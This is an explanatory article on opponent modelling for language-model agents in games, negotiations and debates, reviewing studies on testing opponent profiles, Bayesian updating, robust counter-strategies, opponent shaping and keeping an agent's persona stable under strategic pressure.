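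Saxena and colleagues also found that being told a character's mental states was not always enough. In one of their tests, models had to say how those states changed over a series of scenes. Supplying a correct table of the states raised overall accuracy from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss-20B. A profile that lists an opponent's past beliefs may therefore be of little help to a small model that has to work out the next change itself.

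Larger models can also fail to turn beliefs into successful action. *EnactToM* (2026) tested seven frontier models on tasks that required coordinating with partners who had different information. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of questions about the others' beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. For o3, the figures were 52.5% and 5.0%. These tasks also require planning and good communication, so weak use of beliefs may explain only part of the failure.

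### Inferring what a negotiator wants

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined inference in negotiations between language models. Each negotiation covered five issues, and each side had a private table of how many points every outcome was worth to it. On one issue, both sides wanted the same result. The researchers ran 160 negotiations, froze the transcripts, and asked a model 2,880 sets of questions about them, changing one detail at a time.

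The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of negotiations, but 76.6% of the deals missed the best outcome on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. A deal picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have missed it about as often. The model identified the other side's top priority from the transcript 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Its stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong.

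Many of the errors came from the model projecting its own interests onto the other side. In one variation, the model played an outside analyst who read the same transcript but had a private points table. When that table matched the other side's preferences, the model named the correct top priority 66.6% of the time. When the table was reversed, accuracy fell to 51.6%, although nothing about the other side had changed. Rewriting the other side's messages in a different tone had about a third as much effect.

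A builder could ask for the opponent's preferences in a separate call that leaves out the agent's own table. This should remove the source of the projection, but the study did not test it. The study also used one model to read all the transcripts, and another model might project less.

Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025) report better results in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*. They had eight models estimate a negotiator's preferences from its offers, in sessions of at most 20 rounds. They then ranked every possible deal by the estimated preferences and measured the correlation with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. In a negotiation over a car, the models scored between 0.71 and 0.80, while two standard methods based on counting scored 0.71 and 0.52.

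The counting methods did better in the domain where the two sides' interests conflicted most, scoring 0.90 and 0.89 against 0.58 to 0.85 for the language models. The opponents were easier to read than most people would be, because they were programs that tended to start by asking for what they wanted and then concede. The prompt described this pattern and added that an issue on which the opponent rarely moves is probably important to it, so the models had to infer only what each opponent wanted.

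Ordinary code can do some of the inferring, while the language model decides how to use the result. *SAGE* (2026) describes an agent of this kind for repeated games. The agent summarises the opponent's behaviour over all past games and again over recent ones, and puts both summaries in the prompt, so the model has information about the opponent's long-standing habits and any recent change in them.

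### How to test a profile

None of these experiments covers models released since September 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A builder using a newer model would therefore need to measure whether a profile helps, ideally against several opponents whose true types and beliefs are known. The comparison needs at least four versions of the agent, and a fifth if simulation is an option.

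| Version | Added to the rules and the record of play | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | Nothing | The starting point |
| True profile | An accurate profile of this opponent | The total effect of the profile |
| Shuffled profile | An accurate profile of a different opponent | Whether the content matters |
| Equal token budget | Neutral text or extra reasoning of the same length | Whether extra computation explains the gain |
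| Recursive simulation | Predictions from separate calls | Whether simulation does better than a profile |

The shuffled profile should come from an opponent that would play differently. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, 32 of the 600 shuffled beliefs were almost identical to the true ones, which makes a real effect harder to see. The equal-budget version should add as much text or computation as the method under test. For a 200-word profile, that means 200 words of neutral text. For a simulation, it means the same number of extra calls and reasoning tokens, used for a task such as reviewing a draft reply.

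It is best to score an agent's forecasts separately from its winnings, because it can win with poor forecasts and lose with good ones. It is also best to collect the forecasts after the game, in separate calls that show the model each recorded position, because asking during play can change how the model plays. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.4 state the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next move and the best reply before choosing its own move, its score as hider against ToM2 rose by 9.0 points a match.

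If the opponent is a program, the builder can compare each forecast with the true probability of the move. With other opponents, only the actual move can be observed, and forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)² with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. For an opponent that goes left 70% of the time, a perfect forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while a constant guess of one half scores 0.25. Because this difference is small, it takes many moves to distinguish a good forecast from a guess.

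The builder of a debate can set a fact about one agent in advance and hide it from the other. For example, the utilitarian agent could receive a private ranking of its five favourite arguments, and the Kantian agent would have to use its opponent model to predict which one comes next.

Winnings usually require the larger sample. For an agent that wins a proportion p₁ of its games without a profile and p₂ with one, the standard formula for the number of games per version is

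n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For win rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384 games per version. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so 390 is a sensible target. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 games per version, while a rise to 70% takes about 90. At the earlier prices for the ten-turn trolley debate, 390 debates cost about $195 with a profile and $560 with a depth-2 simulation, excluding reasoning tokens and the cost of running the opponent.

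Games with numerical payoffs can need fewer matches. Xie and colleagues' 9.0-point gain came from 20 matches per condition and had a confidence interval from 3.9 to 14.1. With the same variation, about 120 matches per condition would be enough to detect a gain of 3 points.

The formula counts whole games against independently chosen opponents, so it would be wrong to count each round as a separate observation or to treat repeated runs of one prompt as independent. When Zhang and Sarkar allowed for this kind of repetition, the confidence intervals for their four models widened by a median factor of 4.1. Since width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, returning to the original width would take about 17 times as many trials.

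These results can guide the next change to the agent. If the true profile improves forecasts but not winnings, the builder should work on the instructions for using it, perhaps by having the model state its best reply before it acts. If the shuffled profile helps as much as the true one, the content is probably not responsible for the gain, and a shorter generic prompt may work just as well. If the true profile helps but a profile the model writes from the record of play does not, the builder should focus on collecting better information about opponents.

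## Profiles that are wrong or out of date

A profile that helped in testing can mislead the agent against its next opponent, or halfway through a match. The designer may have assigned the wrong type, such as describing a virtue ethicist as an act utilitarian. The type may be right, but the opponent may differ from it in some way, like a utilitarian who has a worked-out theory of rights. The opponent may have changed since the designer wrote the profile. The opponent may also know what the profile contains and exploit that knowledge.

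Each fault produces a different pattern in the record of play. In the table, the profile gives a 70% chance that the hider goes left, so the seeker always goes left.

| Fault | Trace in the record | Example in hide-and-seek | Seeker's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | Predictions fail from the start | Goes left 30% of the time | −0.4 |
| Individual differs from the type | Most predictions hold, and the failures are mild or concern one topic | Goes left 55% of the time | +0.1 |
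| Opponent changed | Predictions hold up to some point, then fail | Goes left 70% of the time, then 30% | +0.4, then −0.4 |
| Opponent plays against the profile | Predictions fail where the agent relies on them, and the opponent's moves follow the agent's | Always goes right | −1 |

A wrong type and a hostile opponent are easy to confuse because the predictions fail early in both cases. The seeker can tell them apart by going right for a few rounds. A hider with a fixed habit will keep to it, while one that anticipates the seeker will start going left. If the hider does favour the left, the seeker scores 0.8 points less in each of these rounds than it would by going left. Albrecht and Stone also warn that exploratory moves can change the other agent's behaviour in unintended ways.

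### What a late correction costs

Suppose the profile is right for the first half of a 50-round match, and then the hider switches from going left 70% of the time to 30%. The seeker earns 0.4 × 25 = 10 points before the switch. If it takes d rounds to notice, it loses 0.4d points in the meantime, then earns 0.4 in each of the remaining 25 − d rounds by going right:

total = 10 − 0.4d + 0.4 × (25 − d) = 20 − 0.8d

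A seeker that notices after five rounds is left with 16 points, and one that notices after ten is left with 12. A seeker that never notices ends with zero, the same as if it had chosen at random throughout.

The harness could check for the switch by counting left moves in each block of ten rounds and raising an alarm if there are three or fewer. A hider that still goes left 70% of the time would trigger a false alarm in about 1% of blocks, and one that has switched would trigger an alarm in 65%. Raising the limit to four catches 85% of switches but increases false alarms to almost 5%. Ten rounds is a short wait in hide-and-seek, but a ten-turn debate would be over by then.

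How likely the profile must be to be right before the seeker should trust it depends on how it might be wrong. If the hider might instead go left 30% of the time, trusting the profile helps whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the hider might instead know the profile and always go right, a seeker who trusts it gains 0.4 with probability c and loses 1 with probability 1 − c, so c has to exceed 1/1.4, or about 71%.

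### Probabilities over several types

Instead of one profile, the agent can keep several and assign a probability to each. In what Albrecht and Stone call type-based reasoning, each type is a complete rule that gives the probability of every action after any history. The agent begins with prior probabilities and applies Bayes' rule after each observed action:

P(type | action) ∝ P(action | type) × P(type)

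Suppose the Kantian agent starts 80% sure that it faces an act utilitarian and gives the other 20% to a rule utilitarian. It raises the surgeon case, and the opponent replies that nobody would trust a hospital whose rules allowed this. If a rule utilitarian would reply this way 80% of the time and an act utilitarian 20%, multiplying each starting probability by the chance of that reply gives 0.16 for both, so the probabilities move to 50% each. A second reply of the same kind makes the rule utilitarian 80% likely.

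If the list includes the true type or one close to it, the agent can often use the probabilities to identify it after a few observations. Albrecht and Stone also report a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer that if an agent's beliefs give some probability to everything that can really happen, its predictions eventually come arbitrarily close to the true course of play. This long-run result doesn't guarantee accurate predictions within a ten-turn debate, and other work in the survey found that the choice of prior can affect payoffs for a long time.

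Bayes' rule only ranks the types on the list. Suppose the list contains one hider that goes left 70% of the time and another that goes left 30% of the time, and the real hider goes left in 28 of 50 rounds. Each left move multiplies the odds on the first type by 7/3, and each right move divides them by 7/3. With six more lefts than rights, the odds reach about 161 to 1, so the agent is 99.4% sure of a type that fits poorly. A hider of that type would go left 28 times or fewer in only about one match in 40. Albrecht and Stone therefore recommend testing the leading model on its own against the record. If it fails, the agent can change the model or fall back on a cautious default.

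The simple version of the rule also adapts slowly. In the match with the switch, the hider makes about ten more left moves than right moves in the first half, which puts the odds that it favours left at almost 5,000 to 1. After the switch, that lead shrinks by an average of 0.4 per round, so it takes about 25 rounds to disappear, by which time the match is over.

The agent does better if it allows for a switch in advance. Before each update, it can move a little probability from each type to the other, for example 2% if it expects about one switch in 50 rounds. Its confidence in the left-leaning type then never rises above about 98.5%, and four right moves in a row lower it to 41%. The agent will sometimes abandon a correct profile after an unlucky run, but such runs are rare. If the hider hasn't changed, the chance that any given four moves are all to the right is less than 1%.

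A language model can list the types and describe how each would behave. It seems safer to leave the updating to ordinary code, because GPT-5.4 inferred beliefs poorly from a record of moves.

### Limits on trust

The agent can also limit its losses if the profile is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) proposed the restricted Nash response in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play anything, including whatever hurts the agent most. It then computes an equilibrium of this modified game. The result ranges from an ordinary equilibrium strategy that ignores the model, when p is 0, to a best response to the model, when p is 1.

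Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy earns more against the model than the resulting strategy without being more exploitable. In the modified game, the free part of the opponent already exploits the agent as much as possible, so a rival strategy that was no more exploitable would do at least as well against that part. If the rival also did better against the model, it would do better in the modified game overall, which is impossible because the agent is already playing a best response.

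In hide-and-seek, a seeker that goes left with probability s earns 0.4 × (2s − 1) against the hider in the profile, but can lose up to 2s − 1 against a hider that knows s. Going left 75% of the time earns 0.2 and risks 0.5, while going left every time earns 0.4 and risks 1. The gain is always 40% of the risk, so no compromise is especially good. The restricted Nash response jumps from random play to always going left when p passes 5/7, the same 71% threshold as before.

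Poker allows much better compromises, presumably because it has many separate situations and an agent can exploit the opponent's worst mistakes without exposing itself in all of them. Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a little of the winnings against the model made a strategy much less exploitable. They tested their strategies in two-player limit Texas Hold'em and measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player that folds every hand loses 750 on this scale. The table shows results for strategies built to beat a weak program called A60, and for a program that plays close to equilibrium and does not model its opponents.

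| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against seven other programs | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium play | 93 | 0 | 56 |

The experiment also shows what can happen when an individual differs slightly from its type. Two of the programs came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. A best response to one of them won 75 a hand from the other, while a best response to the correct program won 106. With restricted responses, the difference was only 6 (105 compared with 111). An agent that completely trusts a slightly wrong profile can therefore win much less than it would with the right one.

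Safe opponent exploitation sets a stricter limit. The agent tries to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing itself at least the value of the game, which is its expected payoff when both sides play an equilibrium (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation*). Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, worked out when an agent can depart from equilibrium in a repeated game and keep this guarantee in expectation. The opponent must first make a mistake that lowers its own expected payoff even against equilibrium play. Hide-and-seek has no such mistakes, because every hider gets the value of the game against a seeker that chooses at random. A seeker that insists on full safety must therefore always choose at random, so it cannot make use of a profile.

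Albrecht and Stone also describe planning for the worst opponent within some distance of the observed frequencies. If a hider has gone left in 70% of 20 rounds, the usual 95% margin of error is 20 percentage points either way. In the worst case within that margin, the hider goes left only half the time, so the seeker needs more than 20 rounds at this rate before searching left is clearly the better choice.

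A builder could borrow the idea for a debate about a trolley, even though nobody can compute an equilibrium for such a debate. The harness would have the model rate each argument twice, once against the reply that the profile predicts and once against the worst plausible reply. It would then combine the two ratings with weights p and 1 − p, where p is how sure the agent is of the predicted reply. Suppose the surgeon case gets 9 and 2, while a question about what makes a forecast reliable gets 7 and 6. The surgeon case then scores higher only if p is more than two-thirds. The ratings would be rough, and the method is untested, but it would make the agent's trust in the profile explicit and easy to adjust.

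### Agents that revise their own profiles

ToM-Lite's weakness_map stays fixed for the whole debate, so it can't improve as evidence comes in. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent whose opponent profile consists of competing guesses in plain language. GPT-4 writes a hypothesis about the other player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", with the best earlier hypotheses in its prompt for refinement. It then predicts the opponent's next choice separately under the newest hypothesis and up to five older ones. After each encounter, the harness scores every hypothesis:

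V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

where V is the hypothesis's value and r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Once a value reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis until the value drops below 0.7 again. Until then, it uses the newest hypothesis.

Four correct predictions in a row raise a hypothesis's value from 0 to 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23, and a single miss lowers even a perfect value of 1 to 0.4. The rule therefore reacts very quickly to change, but it suits opponents that behave predictably. If a hider goes left 70% of the time, the hypothesis that it usually goes left has an average value of only 0.4, so the agent would keep adopting and dropping a true hypothesis. A lower threshold or a slower learning rate would work better against such an opponent.

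The main test was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players walk around a small map, collect resources that stand for the three moves, and then duel. The table compares Hypothetical Minds with two other agents that also used GPT-4. Reflexion reviews its own results and stores the lessons. PlanReAct uses the same prompts and planning steps as Hypothetical Minds but has no module for modelling the opponent, so it is the fairest comparison. Each figure is the average reward over five episodes.

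| Opponent | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | PlanReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays rock | 50.5 | 17.9 | 15.6 |
| May change its move after two duels | 40.6 | 30.9 | 13.2 |
| Changes its move after one duel | 48.5 | 1.9 | 9.0 |
| Plays whatever beats the agent's last move | 23.2 | −3.5 | 21.1 |

The advantage is large against the fixed opponent and against the one that changes after one duel. Against the opponent that responds to the agent's last move, the lead over PlanReAct is well within the margin of error. The strategy changes came very early, before the agent had much evidence for the old strategy. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the agent would perform against an opponent that changes after 25 rounds of consistent play, although the scoring rule should work well in that case.

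Cross and colleagues also tested the module with parts removed. Scoring the hypotheses improved results, and most of the benefit came from keeping any old hypotheses at all, while keeping more than three helped little further. Each use of the module takes eight calls while the agent is still searching and two once it has a validated hypothesis, so a good profile also saves money. An episode of 1,000 steps cost about $10 with GPT-4 at the time, compared with $4 for PlanReAct.

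*Agent-Pro* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that revised its profiles between games. The agent writes down beliefs about itself and its opponents before every decision. After a game, it compares those beliefs with the outcome and rewrites its instructions, including its notes on each opponent's style. It then replays the same hand against the same opponents and keeps the new instructions only if its score improves. After three failed attempts, it discards the lesson.

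In four-player Texas Hold'em against two trained programs and GPT-3.5, a plain GPT-4 agent won 1.4 chips a game on average. Its average rose to 2.7 when it wrote down its beliefs and to 4.3 when it also learned from past games. A human player won 5.7. In blackjack, where the dealer is the only opponent, the system gave GPT-4 no advantage over Reflexion.

The poker result can't show how much the opponent notes contributed, because the agent revised its general strategy in the same step. The agent also faced the same three opponents in training and testing, so its notes couldn't become outdated. The replay is a sensible safeguard against lessons that sound plausible but are useless, though it works only where the game can be restarted, which rules out negotiations with real customers.

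*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), a poker study, left opponent profiles entirely to the agents. Three Claude agents played 100 hands per session, with or without a file for keeping notes between hands, and with or without instructions on poker strategy. Each of the four combinations ran five times. Agents with the notes file wrote opponent profiles in all ten sessions, with or without the strategy instructions. They began with labels such as "aggressive player" and usually moved on to conditional predictions by hands 8 to 15. Opponent models never appeared in the ten sessions without a notes file.

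Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this kind of modelling. Their comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of memory, because the memoryless agents were told not to write notes, and the researchers checked their grading on samples of such notes. A fairer control, which Lin and Hou suggest, would have the agents write down their thoughts about opponents and then delete them.

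The quality of the profiles is a bigger concern. Of 56 labels checked against actual play, 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which could easily happen by chance. Strongly worded labels tended to describe players who differed more from the rest of the table. But all the players were copies of the same model, so there may have been few real differences to find.

The agents seem to have acted on their notes anyway. Their opening play followed a standard tight-aggressive strategy 67% of the time, compared with 79% for agents that had only the strategy instructions. They were abandoning a sound default because of labels that were barely better than guesses. A restricted Nash response limits this risk. A builder who gives an agent a notes file should therefore also have the harness score the predictions that follow from the notes.

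### Opponents that steer the updating

An opponent can plant misleading evidence to deceive an agent that revises its profile, an attack that a fixed profile avoids. For example, the utilitarian could deliberately fumble its first two replies about rights, wait for the Kantian to record a weakness there, and then give a strong prepared answer when the Kantian builds its closing argument on that point. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, write that existing methods of exploiting opponents are often vulnerable to such deception.

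The opponent in the last row of the Hypothetical Minds table shows how simple steering can be. It always plays the move that would have beaten the agent's previous one, and updating this way makes it predictable. An agent that has just played rock knows that paper is coming and can play scissors, then paper, then rock again, winning every time.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one language model, the shaper, to steer another, the learner. Both were copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The learner updated its weights after every 20-round game to improve its own score. The shaper updated only after every five games and saw a running count of past outcomes, so its training rewarded moves that changed the learner in ways useful to the shaper.

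| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, which has the same payoffs as hide-and-seek, the learner could have broken even by choosing at random, but it lost almost every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just often enough to keep the learner cooperating, then slowly cooperated less. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of past play did not produce these effects, so the extra information alone doesn't explain them.

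Steering can also help both sides, as it did in the stag hunt. The two players do best if both hunt the stag, but a player that hunts it alone gets nothing. Ordinary learners usually settled for hunting hares, the safe option, while a shaper led its partner to hunt the stag every time. A builder may therefore want an agent that works with partners to be easy to influence.

These experiments are weak evidence about how easily an opponent could steer a written profile. The learner changed through training, while an agent like Hypothetical Minds changes only the text in its prompt. The shaper also practised against that particular learner for hundreds of rounds of training, and the moves were single words. A stranger in a debate hasn't practised against the agent, but it can use language to mislead. Either way, an opponent that can predict how the agent will respond to evidence can choose what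 evidence to provide.

Some randomness limits the damage. A hider that knows the seeker's updating rule can win all 50 rounds if the rule is deterministic. The seeker can instead draw its own moves at random using Hedge, the weighting rule in Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent. With a suitable learning rate, Hedge guarantees an expected score over 50 rounds at most 8.3 points below the better of always going left and always going right. One of those two always scores at least zero, so even a hider that knows the rule can win no more than about 8 points on average. Against a hider that goes left 70% of the time, the seeker still earns, on average, at least 11.7 of the 20 points available.

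The agent can also respond directly to signs of steering. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) proposes an algorithm that looks for the best strategy against each of several classes of opponent. When it finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome, which is meant to remove the opponent's incentive to exploit the agent. A debating agent has no obvious equivalent of this punishment, but it can avoid resting its whole case on a weakness that the opponent has displayed suspiciously early.

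### Recursive simulation can be wrong in the same ways

Recursive simulation doesn't avoid these problems, because it also makes assumptions about the opponent. K-Level Reasoning keeps the opponent one level below the agent, regardless of the record of play, and assumes the opponent picks the best response to what it expects. Albrecht and Stone list recursive reasoning among the methods that often can't deal with opponents whose behaviour changes.

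For example, a depth-3 seeker loses 0.4 points a round to a hider that simply goes left 70% of the time, as much as it would lose with an outdated profile. Similarly, if the simulated utilitarian is cleverer than the real one, the Kantian may abandon an argument that would have worked.

The harness can score simulated predictions the way Hypothetical Minds scores its hypotheses. If the predictions fail at every depth the harness tries, the opponent may not be choosing best responses, and a count of its past moves may predict it better.

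## Keeping a strategy from changing the agent's persona

An opponent model helps the agent find the arguments or offers most likely to work, but some of these may conflict with its persona. A strategic override occurs if, for example, the Kantian in the trolley debate bases its argument on the number of lives saved because that would win over the audience.

An agent with a Kantian persona can mention consequences without its strategy overriding that persona. For example, it can tell a utilitarian "even by your own standard, your forecast is unreliable" without accepting the standard. One way to check is to remove from its argument the premise that total welfare decides what is right. If its conclusion still follows from the remaining premises, it is still arguing as a Kantian.

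### How an override happens

An override can start with an instruction that contradicts the persona. The car-negotiation prompt that Cosentino and colleagues printed tells the agent to give nothing away for free, which would contradict a persona described as generous. Unless the designer has said which takes priority, the model may follow the instruction in some turns and the persona in others. A careful reading of the prompt will usually reveal such conflicts. The last line of the sample profile gives the persona priority.

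A strategy can also override the persona through a calculation, even when no instruction in the prompt contradicts the persona. The payoff used to choose a best response usually counts only winning. If the harness has the model predict how well each possible argument will do and then picks the one predicted to do best, the persona has no effect on the choice.

Gradual drift towards the opponent is harder to notice. If the persona takes up 300 tokens, the rules take up 500, and each exchange adds 800, the persona falls from about 38% of the prompt at the first turn to less than 4% at the tenth. Length is only a rough guide to influence, but more and more of the prompt consists of the opponent's vocabulary and the agent's own concessions. A Kantian agent that grants in turn four that numbers matter "other things being equal" may grant a little more in turn six. By turn ten the two sides may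 disagree only about forecasts, even though no single reply looks like an override.

### The price of a persona

Suppose the Kantian agent wins 50% of its debates with Kantian arguments and could win 60% by appealing to consequences. Keeping the persona then lowers its win rate by ten percentage points. If the predictions are accurate, a persona can never raise the win rate, because the best permitted argument can't be better than the best argument overall. A builder who judges versions of the agent only by win rate will therefore tend to select the ones that abandon the persona.

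The harness can prevent this by checking candidate arguments against the persona before it ranks them:

| Candidate argument | Predicted chance of winning | Fits the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to pull the lever saves more lives over time | 60% | No |
| Nobody could accept a rule that lets bystanders choose who dies | 50% | Yes |
| Pulling the lever uses a person merely as a means | 35% | Yes |

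A strict rule removes the first argument, so the agent uses the second. A softer method subtracts a penalty from arguments that don't fit the persona. With a penalty of 15 points, the first argument scores 45 and loses to the second. But if its predicted chance of winning rose to 70%, it would score 55 and the Kantian agent would use it. A penalty may be good enough for a sales agent that is meant to be cheerful. A strict rule makes more sense for a tutoring program, because a Kant who turns utilitarian whenever that is more likely to win teaches students something false about Kant.

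### The identity filter in the Heterogeneous Debate Engine

Masłowski and Chudziak's debate engine has a safeguard of this kind, but it filters what goes into the prompt instead of the finished arguments. Each philosopher agent has an identity graph, a network of beliefs and values, each with a certainty between 0 and 1. The graphs average 34 nodes. Six core beliefs per agent have a certainty of 1, which marks them as immutable. Each agent also has a list of negative constraints, such as "REJECT: Reducing morality to calculation".

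Masłowski and Chudziak give the filter as an equation. The working memory for the next reply is the existing working memory plus any facts just retrieved from the identity graph that don't violate a negative constraint. Suppose the Kantian retrieves two items, that persons have a dignity beyond price and that a duty lapses once enough lives are at stake. The filter would delete the second, and the model would write its reply with only the first.

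As written, the equation filters only facts from the identity graph. It doesn't filter the opponent profile, which is also in the prompt, or anything the model learned about ethics in training. These seem likelier sources of utilitarian reasoning than a graph of Kant's own beliefs. The filter also runs before the model writes, so it can't catch a reply that abandons the persona.

Masłowski and Chudziak write that storing identity and strategy separately ensures a strategic override will not compromise the persona. Their experiments don't test that claim, because no variant kept the same material in a single store. The identity module also combines retrieval with filtering, and the experiments don't isolate the filter's contribution. Identity and strategy text also end up in the same prompt, wherever the harness stores them.

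The opponent profile raised doctrinal accuracy in these debates, so there is no sign that the strategy overrode the agent's persona. But the measure counts keywords, so a sentence such as "my duty under the categorical imperative is to save the greatest number" would pass despite its utilitarian conclusion.

The averages also hide differences between philosophers. Without the full system, Aquinas sometimes scored zero because the agent fell back on generic morality, and Mill scored 0.33 in the debate about pushing and pulling. With both modules, each scored 1.00. A builder with several personas should therefore test each one. Users may not report the failures. No students noticed when a single tutor with access to all the philosophers' works defended pulling the lever on Kant's behalf, which Masłowski and Chudziak consider fundamentally contrary to Kant's views.

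Another design has the agent form its strategy from its persona's point of view, instead of storing the two separately. In *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2025) built agents that each have one dominant personality trait and play a trust game with people. After each round, the agent reviews it from the standpoint of its assigned personality, then uses that review to reason about the other player and plan its next move. If a partner keeps betraying it, an agreeable agent is meant to become more careful, and a neurotic one more anxious. This design might suit an agent whose persona is a temperament better than one whose persona is committed to a doctrine.

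### What ID-RAG measured

The debate engine's identity module adapts *ID-RAG* (Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues, 2025), a method designed to stop agents from losing their personas in long simulations. Many agents store their experiences and character traits in a single memory. As that memory grows, recent trivia can crowd out the traits. ID-RAG stores the traits in a separate graph and retrieves some of them before every action.

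In Platnick and colleagues' version, one model call takes the agent's current situation and selects which kinds of facts to look for, such as values or political beliefs. Code then finds matching entries in the graph and turns each into a short sentence, for example "Alice is politically Conservative". The harness adds these sentences to the prompt, and the model chooses an action. Platnick and colleagues mention a gate that would block actions that contradict the persona, but they leave it to future work. Masłowski and Chudziak therefore added the deletion of conflicting facts themselves, and the ID-RAG results are not evidence for it.

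The test was a simulated mayoral election with five agents. Alice and Bob were the candidates, and a third agent spread disinformation about Alice. The simulation ran for seven steps, each representing an hour, and the researchers repeated it four times per condition. At every step, Alice and Bob answered 20 questions about their own identities, and a program measured how close each answer was in meaning to the correct one.

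Agents with the ordinary memory had average similarity scores of about 0.56 with GPT-4o, 0.53 with GPT-4o mini and 0.51 with Qwen2.5-7B. These scores measure similarity, not the percentage of correct answers. For the two GPT models, they declined as the simulation went on, which directly measures drift. ID-RAG helped GPT-4o mini the most. At the last step, Alice scored 0.58 with ID-RAG and 0.51 without it, and Bob scored 0.60 with it and 0.52 without it.

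The quiz comparison is biased towards ID-RAG, because agents that had it could consult their graphs while answering, which explains part of the gain. The agents' actions are more informative. GPT-4.1 rated how well each action fitted the persona, and Alice's actions fitted better with ID-RAG for both GPT models. They fitted better still when the prompt always contained the whole graph, which had only 17 nodes, so retrieval seems unnecessary for a capable model at that size. Even the debate engine's 34 nodes would probably fit into a few hundred words, which the harness could repeat near the end of every prompt.

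GPT-4o mini may be an exception. With the whole graph in the prompt, its simulations took 409 minutes on average, compared with 218 for ID-RAG and 524 for the ordinary memory. Platnick and colleagues suspect that the unfiltered list overwhelmed the smaller model and led to circular conversations. GPT-4o, by contrast, was fastest with the whole graph.

Bob's actions generally fitted his persona less well than Alice's fitted hers. Platnick and colleagues attribute this partly to the election's focus on environmental issues, since Bob opposes environmentalism. Like the Kantian, Bob had a persona that made it harder to win. The study didn't vary how much the agents knew about each other, so it can't show whether an opponent model would have made this conflict worse.

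A high persona score can be misleading. The Qwen agents' actions scored around 9 out of 10 in every condition, but mainly because the agents were stuck in repetitive conversations and did almost nothing that could contradict their personas.

### Recursive simulation and cooperation

An agent's conduct can change even if nobody tells it to be ruthless. In Zhang and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, pairs of agents switched from cooperation to betrayal as their level rose from K=1 to K=3. The change was gradual in the mixed pairings, where the K=1 player always cooperated and its opponent betrayed it more often as the opponent's level rose.

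| Player's level | Depth | Times it betrayed a K=1 partner, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| K=1 | 0 | 0 |
| K=2 | 1 | 3 |
| K=3 | 2 | 9 |
| K=4 | 3 | 10 |

Ten trials is a small sample, and the results at K=2 were erratic. When two K=2 players faced each other, one betrayed eight times and the other three, although both used the same method. But the rise from no betrayals to ten is too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues studied rational play, not personas, so the result concerns the model's default behaviour. If a builder had described the agent as a loyal partner, the same change would still count as the strategy overriding the persona.

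K-Level Reasoning hardly affected how believable agents were in Sotopia, where each agent plays a character with a name, an occupation and a personality. Believability covers how natural the behaviour is and how well it fits the character. GPT-4o scored 8.97 out of 10 both with a plain prompt and with K-Level Reasoning, while Llama 3.1 70B rose from 8.88 to 8.97. Llama's score for following social rules also rose from −0.70 to 0, which means it no longer lost points for breaking them.

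These scores are somewhat reassuring, but they were already close to the maximum, so a small loss of character might not show, and the judge was another language model. The agents also ran at K=2, while most of the change in the prisoner's dilemma came at K=3. An agent can also speak in character while making choices the character would not make.

### Greedy, fair and selfless bargainers

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested personas and theory-of-mind prompting together. Two agents played an ultimatum game, in which a proposer proposes how to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects. After a rejection, the proposer could make another offer, for up to five rounds. If they still had no deal, both got nothing.

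Each agent was greedy, fair or selfless. The prompt asked it to decide directly, think step by step, or reason about beliefs, desires and intentions (its own, the other agent's, or both). Six models and ten games per combination made 2,700 games in total. The researchers set a norm for each persona based on experiments with people. A greedy proposer should ask for at least 70% of the money, a fair one for 50% and a selfless one for at most 30%.

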